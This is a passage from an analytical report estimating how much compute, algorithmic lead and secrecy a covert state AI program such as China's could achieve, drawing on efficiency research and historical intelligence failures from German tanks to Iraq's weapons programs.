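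Even the price trend depends heavily on the method. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, only about a halving. The price buyers paid per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more tokens. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the estimate by 0.49 log points, two thirds of its size. Roodman and Bye's figure is useful for judging how cheaply a rival could run a secret model after a year or two, but it should not be used to estimate how much compute the rival needed to train one.

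### A lead in methods, counted in chips

If efficiency grows at a steady rate, an analyst can convert a lead in methods into an equivalent number of chips:

**equivalent chips = actual chips × (yearly efficiency gain)^(years of lead)**

The covert project described earlier has 33,000 H100s and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency triples each year, a secret one-year lead in methods would let the project get as much from its chips as others get from 100,000. A two-year lead would let it match 300,000, which would draw about 500 megawatts including losses. With or without a lead, the site would draw 55 megawatts, and customs records and satellite images would be the same.

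| Yearly gain | Six-month lead | One-year lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 3× | 1.7× | 3× | 9× |
| 10× | 3.2× | 10× | 100× |

Outsiders know the size of China's chip stock to within a factor of about two. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a hidden algorithmic lead of just under eight months would matter as much as that uncertainty. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, a lead of just under four months would be enough.

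Extra effective compute adds less capability than these multipliers suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. At that rate, a one-year lead in methods, equivalent to a threefold increase, adds about 7 points, and a two-year lead, equivalent to a ninefold increase, adds about 14. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. A one-year lead in methods would therefore put a secret model about six months ahead of a public one trained on the same number of chips, and a two-year lead about a year ahead. The lead in capability is shorter because the frontier also advances through larger training runs.

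Seven points is still a large gap on the index. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166, only four points above GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

### Gains that grow with scale

The estimates above use a single multiplier, which treats an improvement as worth the same to everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tests that assumption by replacing the multiplier with a function f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some performance, the new one needs C ÷ f(C). When f rises with C, the same improvement is worth more to developers who train larger models.

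"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" reports experiments on small language models of up to 29 million parameters, trained with and without well-known algorithmic improvements from the years up to 2023. Together the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Adding published estimates for improvements the experiments did not test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76 times. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (2024) had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

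Most of the missing gain appeared when they changed the scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design that dominated language modeling before 2017, grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they raised the performance target. They extrapolated it to 352-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023. Another gain that depends on scale came from correcting the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. OpenAI researchers had published a rule in 2020, and DeepMind researchers published a better one, known as Chinchilla, in 2022. With everything else included, the total is:

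**352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (other improvements) ≈ 3,400**

This is still 6.5 times short of 22,000, and it depends on extrapolating four or five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those on LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷. A slightly different slope would change the figure of 352 considerably. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute is more secure, because Gundlach and colleagues observed that growth within the range they tested.

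Ho gives two points on that curve, a 6.3-fold advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10¹⁶. Between those points, each tenfold reduction in compute cut the benefit of the switch by a factor of about 2.6. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that pre-training efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. At those rates, a two-year lead in methods would be equivalent to having about six times as many chips for a frontier developer and a little over twice as many for a small one.

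The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a hypothetical series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant two times that of ordinary Transformers. Some of the historical threefold gain therefore came from using already known methods in larger runs. A secret lead can consist only of methods that others lack, so it probably cannot grow as quickly as the historical rate suggests.

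### What it takes to find a method

A state has to test the methods it invents, and tests use chips. If good ideas always needed large experiments, a count of the state's chips would bound how much it could discover as well as how much it could train.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked at how much compute past ideas had needed. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3, and went back to the paper that introduced each one. He estimated the total operations in its experiments and the combined speed of the hardware. A few examples show the range, with his hardware speeds converted to H100s:

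| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2016 | splits text into pieces of words | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer, 2017 | design of nearly all current language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm, 2019 | keeps values inside the model stable | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| ZeRO, 2020 | spreads a large model over many chips | negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | speeds up a central calculation | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |

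A single H100 at 35% utilization could repeat all the training behind the Transformer paper in about 32 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation to develop, because they reorganize the same arithmetic and researchers only had to check that it ran faster.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have fitted under a cap on each project's compute. About half would have fitted under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and that American chip controls probably don't slow the discovery of methods in rival states.

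If anything, a cap would have slowed progress even less than the count of innovations suggests. The Transformer, the most valuable innovation on the list, fits easily under both limits and was among those that took the least compute to test. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the number of operations used to develop an algorithmic innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the combined speed of the hardware used has grown about 2.1-fold. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. Even that would be easy to hide, since 1,000 H100s draw little more than a megawatt and could finish the work in about a month.

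His figures come from published successes, so they leave out failed experiments and the earlier work each paper built on. They also leave out later tests at full scale, the leading companies' private work, and everything after pre-training. These omissions are large. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. They report similar proportions at Chinese companies and for a family of fully open models.

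If a project divided its compute as OpenAI does, a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP would come with another 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP of experiments. The total of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about 90,000 H100s for a year, whereas the final run alone would occupy 33,000 for 100 days. Those 90,000 chips are less than 3% of what China will probably have on its soil at the end of 2026, so the compute requirement does not rule out a secret program of original research, but it makes one much harder to hide than the final run. A project that copied published methods could skip many of the experiments, but it would have no lead in methods.

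Barnett and Gundlach et al. draw opposite lessons about chip limits. Barnett cites evidence that most ideas first worked in small experiments. Gundlach et al. argue that some of the best ideas look unremarkable in small experiments, so a developer short of chips may never notice them. The error in the 2020 rule for dividing compute supports their view, because later researchers traced it partly to the small models in the original tests. Ho also quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A state short of chips would probably still find plenty of ideas, but it would have trouble telling the good ones from the bad because that requires large tests, which chip counts can constrain.

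### Research done by AI

The argument about experiments becomes more important as AI does more of the research. A state could in principle make up for a shortage of researchers with copies of a model. How quickly that would produce better methods depends on whether the supply of chips for experiments still limits progress.

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, express the feedback as a product of three terms. If it exceeds 1, AI progress speeds up without extra chips or people:

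**return to research × research boost per index point × index points per 2.7-fold gain in efficiency > 1**

They set the return to research at about 1, since efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is 6.5, as above, so the product passes 1 if each extra point on the capabilities index makes research at least 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5). They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. That gives a product of about 0.6, too low for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they think it is rising.

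The least certain estimate is the boost to research, because nobody knows how well AI labor can substitute for experiments. Whitfill and a colleague tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labor and compute, but their results were inconclusive. Ho expects compute to remain a strong limit and leans against an explosive acceleration. He adds that this argument applies less well to gains from better data, which might not need ever-larger runs. A July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI describes another possible limit, which is that dividing research among millions of AI workers and recombining their results may be hard however many chips there are.

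IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking shows its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking had found no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

A covert project needs chips whether or not experiments limit algorithmic progress, either for the experiments or to run AI researchers. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A small team with a few hundred chips could still have a very good idea, but it could not secretly run a huge automated laboratory.

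### How methods spread

Developers rarely keep a valuable method to themselves for long. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on September 12, 2024, without explaining how it had trained them. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a model of similar ability, with a paper describing its method. Ho finds the short gap unsurprising if efficiency improves several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek also learned from other models' outputs.

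Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Part of that delay is the time techniques take to spread from the largest developers to everyone else.

This limits how far a rival can fall behind, and an analyst should assume that it knows every published method and can work out much of what released products reveal. It does little to limit how far a secret project could get ahead. DeepSeek knew that reasoning models were possible because OpenAI was selling one, and it could study how the product behaved. A project that releases nothing gives competitors no such hint, while its own staff can read everyone else's papers. (Companies that delay their papers gain a little of the same advantage.)

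Others can still find a secret method on their own. If a project keeps making discoveries and the rest of the field finds each of them after some delay, its lead settles at roughly:

**lead = (yearly gain from its secret discoveries)^(average years until others find them)**

Suppose the field triples efficiency each year, and the secret team's own discoveries add a tenth as much progress, or about 12% a year. If others take two years on average to find each discovery, the team's lead settles at about 1.25-fold. To hold a threefold lead with the same delay, the team would have to add about 73% a year, half as much progress as everyone else combined. That seems out of reach for 150 people. The team's American competitors also have unpublished methods, which reduce its lead over them.

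The delay is the uncertain part of this calculation. The four-month delay for reasoning models is probably too short for a well-kept secret, because OpenAI had shown everyone what to look for. The rule for dividing compute between model size and training data may be a better guide. DeepMind's researchers corrected the published rule in 2022, two years after it appeared, and a company that had spotted the error in 2020 and kept quiet could have had an advantage until then. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction gave a 3.7-fold efficiency gain at the scale of 2023 models, although they don't know how many developers followed the old rule.

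### One large discovery

Extrapolating a steady rate of progress cannot bound the gain from a discovery that changes the rate. After reasoning models arrived, the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the early gain from reasoning was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in training compute on some science and mathematics tests, or about two years of ordinary progress at threefold a year.

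The Transformer was a bigger advance, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate made training about 77 times as compute-efficient as with the LSTM at 2017 compute levels. If a project with 33,000 H100s secretly found something equally good, it would get as much from them as others would from 2.5 million, about three quarters of all the chips that will probably be in China at the end of 2026.

Measurements at a fixed score tend to miss jumps to new abilities, because they require an older system that reached the same score, and for a new ability no such system exists. Hernandez and Brown acknowledged this in 2020. They argued that the progress that first makes an ability possible is astronomically larger than the gains that can be measured afterwards, and that efficiency may often improve faster before an ability first appears than after.

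The historical record gives only a rough idea of how often large algorithmic jumps occur. If the Transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024 are counted as the two large jumps since 2012, one occurs about every seven years, which is a 13% chance in any given year. A covert project doing a twentieth of the world's AI research would then have about a 0.7% chance per year of making the next such discovery first, or 3% to 4% over five years. This estimate rests on only two events, and the one-twentieth share is invented. A project limited to small experiments might also miss an idea that pays off only at scale, while AI systems capable of research would raise the odds for everyone who can run them. An analyst could defend anything from well under 1% to several percent a year, and better counts of chips or data centers would barely narrow that range.

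## Past estimates of rivals' secret programs

Governments have often tried to bound rivals' secret programs, and in several cases archives, inspectors or defectors later revealed what the rival had. Those cases show how large the errors in such estimates can be and which kinds of evidence tend to produce them.

### Tanks and serial numbers

In early 1943, American analysts at the embassy in London began using the markings on captured German equipment to estimate German production. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes the method and compares its results with the German armaments ministry's figures, which became available after the war.

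Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and its enemy captures a few at random. The highest captured number is a floor, since at least that many tanks exist. The true total is probably higher by about the average gap between the captured numbers:

**N = m + m/k − 1**

The estimated total is N = m + m/k − 1, where m is the highest serial number captured and k is the number of tanks captured. If four captured tanks have the numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60, the estimate is 60 + 60/4 − 1 = 74.

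The same sample gives an upper bound. If the true total is N, the chance that all k captured tanks come from the first m is about (m/N)^k. That chance falls to 5% when N = m × 20^(1/k), so the four tanks above give a 95% upper bound of about 127. With 20 captured tanks, the bound would be 16% above the highest number.

The formula assumes that the factory skips no numbers and that every tank is equally likely to be captured. German tank makers skipped some numbers because they started each new model at a new block of 100. The analysts noticed that 42% of the captured Mark II numbers fell in the first quarter of a block and only 10% in the last, and they corrected for the unused numbers. Later they relied more on gearboxes, which the makers numbered in one or two unbroken series.

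| Month | Actual output | Serial-number estimate | Conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

Conventional intelligence estimates were four to eight times too high. Agents and prisoners had supplied so many contradictory reports that analysts could find support for almost any figure, and they relied on what seemed reasonable. Ruggles and Brodie think German propaganda about the early victories had influenced that judgment.

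The serial-number method could work with little evidence. Before the Normandy landings, the Western Allies had only two of Germany's new Panther tanks to examine. Analysts read the mold numbers on their wheels' rubber tires, worked out how many molds the tire makers had, and asked British manufacturers how many wheels a mold could produce. They estimated that Germany made 270 Panthers in February 1944, and the true figure was 276.

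The method's failures are more instructive for finding hidden programs. Analysts underestimated assault gun production by 71% in 1942 and 62% in 1943 because the teams in the field preferred to collect markings from tanks. They estimated that Germany had made at least 670 V-2 rockets by mid-September 1944, when it had made 1,900. Most of the missing rockets were experimental models that Germany had numbered in a separate series and never fired at England or Belgium. Serial numbers gave good estimates only for series that analysts had sampled.

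For the V-1 flying bomb the error went the other way. Analysts counted components and estimated 18,000 bombs for June and July 1944, but a shortage of sheet metal had probably held output to 6,000 or fewer. A count of Huawei's logic dies that ignored the shortage of memory would go wrong in the same way. (A chipmaker could also defeat the serial-number method altogether by numbering its products at random.)

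### The first Soviet bomb

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) follows the CIA's forecasts from October 1946, when its analysts expected a Soviet atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated both dates in a report on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

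The most probable date given for the first Soviet atomic bomb was almost four years too late. The earliest date, in effect an upper bound on Soviet progress, was also about ten months too late. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* had described mid-1950 as the first date when a finished bomb was even "remotely possible". A joint committee of the intelligence agencies gave the same earliest date in July 1949, according to the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), so agreement between agencies did not prevent the error. The British forecast, January 1951, was also too late.

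Western analysts of the Soviet bomb program reasoned from its supply of uranium, a scarce and necessary input, much as analysts of Chinese AI now reason from chips. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and the United States and Britain had bought up foreign sources and restricted exports of equipment. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

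The CIA had a sign that its estimate of Soviet uranium reserves was too low. From late 1946, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can separate uranium metal from its ore. The plant was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce 60 tons of uranium metal, while the United States made only three to five tons of calcium a year. Analysts judged that the known reserves could not support a project of that size, so they discounted the calcium evidence and kept their reserves estimate. Even by their own figures, the ore would have lasted more than three years at that rate, if the Soviets could mine it fast enough.

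An upper bound based on a scarce input can be too low if it misses a source of that input. Estimates of Huawei's output based on its supply of high-bandwidth memory share this weakness.

The analysts also based their estimates of the Soviet program's pace on the American program. But Steury points out that the Soviets knew a bomb would work and had help from espionage, German scientists and material the United States had published. A rival that follows a leader can avoid the leader's dead ends, as DeepSeek may have done when it matched OpenAI's first reasoning models within months.

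The United States found out quickly once the Soviet Union had the bomb. According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, the U.S. military had an interim network for detecting nuclear tests running by the spring of 1949. Aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days of the Soviet test, and President Truman announced the test in September.

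### Bombers and missiles that did not exist

In the 1950s American analysts made the opposite mistake. American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers at a Moscow air show in July 1955, and Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many. The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies, predicted that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the period.

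CIA economists who had studied Soviet factory markings doubted the figure. In photographs of Bisons, they found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was therefore making planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh everything else it knew. But much of that knowledge rested on an assumption about Soviet aims. Analysts had calculated that Moscow would need about 500 bombers to attack the targets they thought it wanted to hit, and they interpreted the other evidence to fit that number.

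According to Fred Kaplan, when the bomber forecast collapsed in 1957, Air Force intelligence reused the number 500 for Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet Union had just tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The projections that followed became known as the missile gap. The first two rows below come from CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review. The third comes from the 1961 estimate, reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

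| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force | For |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible | mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | September 1961 |

Even the last figure was too high. The Soviet Union had put its clumsy first-generation missile on only four launchers at one site, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

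American analysts had very little evidence about Soviet ICBM deployment, and they decided that the lack of firm evidence could not count as a sign that the missiles were absent. Each military service also had an interest in the answer. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest estimates, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest. In early 1960, even the lowest estimates allowed for about 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961. According to a history released by the Defense Department, an interagency working group correctly concluded in April 1960 that the test range was the only operational ICBM site, but the official projection stood for more than a year afterwards.

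Satellite photographs settled the question of whether the Soviet Union led in missiles. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable pictures of the country than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. Colonel Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet officer spying for the West, reported in 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing when he boasted about his missiles.

By September 1961, US analysts thought they had good coverage of just over half the territory where Soviet ICBMs were most likely to be. They had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected. Finding only five with that much coverage was strong evidence against a large force. A force of 140 launchers, at eight per complex, would have needed about 18 complexes. If each had an even chance of appearing in the photographs, the chance of finding five or fewer would have been only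 about 5%. But the photographs would have missed a single extra complex about half the time. For the same reason, a partial search of China's data centers is much better evidence against a huge secret program with many clusters than against one secret cluster.

The 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet medium-range launchers at 250 to 300, almost the same as before, and the photographs had confirmed that figure. Analysts had therefore been about right on the missiles the Soviet Union had deployed in large numbers, but badly wrong on those it had only tested.

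Analysts still forecast poorly after they had good photographs. In the 1960s they underestimated future Soviet ICBM deployments by about as many launchers as they had overestimated them in the 1950s, according to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*. They had not expected Soviet leaders to sacrifice so much to match the United States. Later forecasts were too high again. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) cites projections of up to 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, roughly twice as many as the Soviet Union ended up with. IFP's figures for Chinese chips at the end of 2027 are also forecasts, so they deserve less trust than a count of the chips China already has.

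### Biological weapons under a treaty

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Over the next twenty years it built the world's largest biological weapons program, according to *Biohazard*, the memoir of Alibek, a former senior manager in the program. He writes that the program stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox.

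Much of the Soviet biological weapons program operated inside Biopreparat, an organization that outwardly did civilian pharmaceutical work. Satellites were little help, because the tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and vaccine plants and weapons plants look alike from above. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued about that explanation for more than a decade.

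Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major research institute in the Soviet biological weapons program, changed Western views of the program after he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris in October 1989. Five months later, the United States and Britain jointly demanded that Moscow end the program, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US Congress.

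Insiders don't know everything, though. Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know about decisions made at the top. Some accounts also exaggerated what the weapons could do. According to the congressional testimony, there is no evidence for reports that the Soviet Union had put biological warheads on ICBMs. Soviet bombers could have spread the agents over Europe and China, but not over the continental United States outside Alaska.

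The case gives a rough check on the invented leak rate used earlier, under which each insider had a 1% chance a year of exposing a secret project. The Soviet program ran for 17 years under the treaty before a director defected. If only 1,000 people understood its purpose, that is one decisive exposure in 17,000 person-years, or about 0.006% a year per person. At that rate, a team of 148 would have less than a 1% chance of exposure in a year, compared with 77% at the invented rate. The rate for Chinese AI researchers is probably higher, because Soviet scientists could rarely travel abroad, but Beijing's new travel limits would bring it closer to the Soviet one.

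### Iraq in 1991 and 2002

Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. When the American air campaign began in January 1991, the target list contained two nuclear sites, but UN inspectors found more than twenty after the war.

Iraq had been enriching uranium partly with calutrons, huge electromagnets that sort atoms by weight. The United States had used them in the Manhattan Project and then dropped them for more efficient methods, so analysts were not looking for them. The main plant at Tarmiya had no security fence, and its power came through buried cables from a substation several kilometers away. American commanders had it bombed without knowing what it was for. Inspectors learned about the calutrons largely from an Iraqi engineer who defected after the war. Iraq had not yet enriched enough uranium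 for a bomb.

Tarmiya was a large building in plain view, and analysts missed it because they were wrong about how a rival would proceed. An analyst who assumes that China would train a secret model only on the best Nvidia chips could make the same mistake, since Meituan says it has trained a large model on Chinese chips.

Eleven years later American analysts erred in the other direction. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, probably including 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents, and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The main physical evidence for the nuclear claim was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it. The Energy Department's centrifuge experts thought they were more likely for artillery rockets, and the experts were right.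 After the invasion in 2003, a large American search team found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

A presidential commission reported in 2005 that U.S. intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. Remembering 1991, analysts took missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. UN inspectors returned in late 2002 and visited hundreds of sites without finding stockpiles. An analyst who was 90% sure the stockpiles existed and gave the inspections a 70% chance of finding them should then have been only about 73% sure. An analyst who assumed that Iraq could hide anything would have stayed at 90% however many sites the inspectors visited.

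### Counting with full access

All of these analysts worked from outside. Nuclear accounting gives an idea of how precise a count can be when the owner does it, with every record and every building open. The owner compares the stock that the books imply with the stock that it can measure:

**inventory difference = (material made or acquired − recorded removals) − measured stock**

In 1996 the US Energy Department published a material balance for American plutonium. The country had made or acquired 111.4 tonnes since 1944. After subtracting plutonium used in bombs and tests, discarded as waste or otherwise removed, the department calculated that it should have 102.3 tonnes, but it could find only 99.5. An update in 2012 reduced the difference from 2.8 tonnes to 2.4, or about 2% of the total made or acquired.

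The department attributes the gap mainly to poor early measurements, plutonium stuck in pipes and bad estimates of waste, not to theft. But inspectors treat 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb, so the 2.4-tonne gap would be enough for about 300.

If an inspector with full access could account for all but 2% of China's roughly 3.3 million H100 equivalents, about 70,000 would be missing, twice the number needed to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 100 days. Chips should be easier to count than plutonium, since they don't dissolve or stick to pipes, so a good inspection could leave a smaller share unaccounted for. But accounting covers only declared stocks. Iraq didn't need to divert much of its declared uranium because it had built a separate program that inspectors never saw.

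### Which of these cases AI resembles

The table compares each estimate with what the rival turned out to have.

| Program | Main evidence | Estimate as a multiple of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| German tanks, August 1942 | agents, prisoners, extrapolation | 4.5 |
| German tanks, August 1942 | serial numbers | 0.96 |
| V-2 rockets to September 1944 | serial numbers of fired rockets | 0.35 or more |
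| Soviet ICBM launchers, estimated in 1960 for 1961 | test flights, assumed Soviet goals | 35–50 |
| Soviet ICBM launchers, September 1961 | satellite photographs | 2.5–6 |
| Iraqi nuclear sites, 1991 | imagery, declared sites | under 0.1 |
| US plutonium, 2009 | full access | within 3% |

Analysts did best with large, specialized objects that they could photograph or sample, such as tanks and missile launchers. They did badly with biological weapons, which used ordinary equipment in ordinary buildings. The Iraqi calutrons were an exception, because they were large and specialized and filled a plant that satellites could see, but analysts did not recognize what they were looking at.

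Analysts usually guessed too high when they filled gaps in the evidence by starting from what a rival seemed to want, as with the Soviet bombers and missiles of the 1950s, and they guessed too low when they started from the inputs or sites they already knew about, as with Soviet uranium and Iraq in 1991. The underestimates of the 1960s are an exception, because analysts then thought Soviet leaders wanted less than they did. Most of these cases are famous failures, and historians write less about correct estimates, so the typical error is probably smaller than the table suggests.

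Analysts can bound a country's total AI training hardware, as they could with missiles, because a few companies make the chips and the buildings that house them are large. But missile launchers had one purpose, whereas the same H100 can run a chatbot, a bank's fraud checks or a secret training run. A chip is more like Iraq's aluminum tubes, and analysts who find one learn little about what its owner is doing with it. They can therefore bound how much computing a state could devote to a secret project much better than they can estimate how much it does devote.

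AI research is closer to the Soviet biological program. It needs a few hundred specialists in ordinary offices, and most of the work looks the same whether its purpose is commercial or military. Unlike the Soviet program, though, original research at the frontier also needs many chips for experiments, which helps outsiders estimate its scale.

A secret AI project would also lack the detectable tests that gave weapons programs away, because a developer can train and test a model inside one building. The Soviet bomb test scattered radioactive debris, and Soviet missiles had to fly thousands of kilometers in tests within range of American radar.

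Another difference is that AI changes faster. Plutonium and missile launchers stay dangerous for decades, so an old mistake about them can matter for a long time. A hidden stock of AI chips loses much of its value within a few years as newer chips arrive, so mistakes about old purchases matter less over time. But analysts also have less time to correct their mistakes. The United States took almost four years to correct its missile gap estimates, and at the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, frontier training compute would rise several hundredfold in that time. The CIA's earliest date for the Soviet bomb was off by only ten months, a modest error in 1949. Current estimates put Chinese AI between two months and a year behind American AI, so a ten-month error could hide a Chinese lead.

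## Models that combine the evidence

The analysts who misjudged Soviet missiles and Iraqi weapons had several kinds of evidence and weighed them largely by instinct. To build a formal model, an analyst has to write the weights down, so others can dispute them. Few people have built one for hidden AI programs, and the most complete published model assumes a treaty that doesn't exist.

### Joining separate signals

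The odds rule for laboratories that stop publishing also works for several signals at once. The analyst starts with the prior odds of a hidden project, meaning the odds before the new evidence, and multiplies them by each signal's likelihood ratio. Multiplying is correct only if the signals are independent.

Suppose the prior probability of a hidden cluster is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and for a year satellites find nothing and no insider talks. If satellites had a 60% chance of finding the cluster and insiders had a 35% chance of exposing it, the odds are multiplied by 0.4 and 0.65, and the probability falls to about 6%.

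But a state that hides its buildings well probably also guards its staff well. Suppose half the states that would try this are careful and half are careless. Each year, satellites find 30% of the careful states' clusters and 90% of the careless ones', while insiders expose 10% and 60%. The averages are still 60% and 35%, and after one quiet year the probability of a hidden project is about 8%, close to the simple answer. After three quiet years, the simple method gives 0.4% and the correct one gives 3%. A project still hidden by then almost certainly belongs to a careful state, so another year of searching has a 37% chance of exposing it, compared with 74% under the simple method.

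Evidence for a project can mislead in a similar way. Suppose three newspapers report a secret laboratory, and each report would triple the odds that the laboratory exists if it had its own source. Starting from a probability of 5%, three independent reports would raise it to about 59%. If all three relied on the same official, they would count as one report and raise it to only about 14%.

Shared sources matter for quantities too. If n estimates are equally uncertain and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

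**error of the average = error of one estimate × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n)**

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips has a 90% range of about 2.3-fold either side of its middle value. Averaging three independent estimates of that quality on a logarithmic scale would narrow the range to about 1.6-fold. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging would narrow it only to 2.2-fold. The published smuggling estimates share much of their evidence, so 2.2-fold is probably closer to the truth.

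### How much a treaty cheat could hide

The fullest published model of a hidden AI program is part of *AI 2040*, a long scenario with more than a dozen supplements from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way. *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on July 9, 2026, recommends Plan A, a policy in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its supplement "Covert AI Projects" estimates how much computing power China could keep out of the deal.

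Under the deal, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones and move them into data centers that the other side can audit. Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains in the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* why the team thinks this is possible. Most chips sit in data centers too large to hide easily, and inspectors could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Auditors inside the chip factories would track new chips.

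A cheating state would therefore have to divert chips before the deal. The supplement estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100e, before accounting for the chance that someone finds the project later. The scenario's branch about a covert Chinese project assumes only about 500,000 H100e, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

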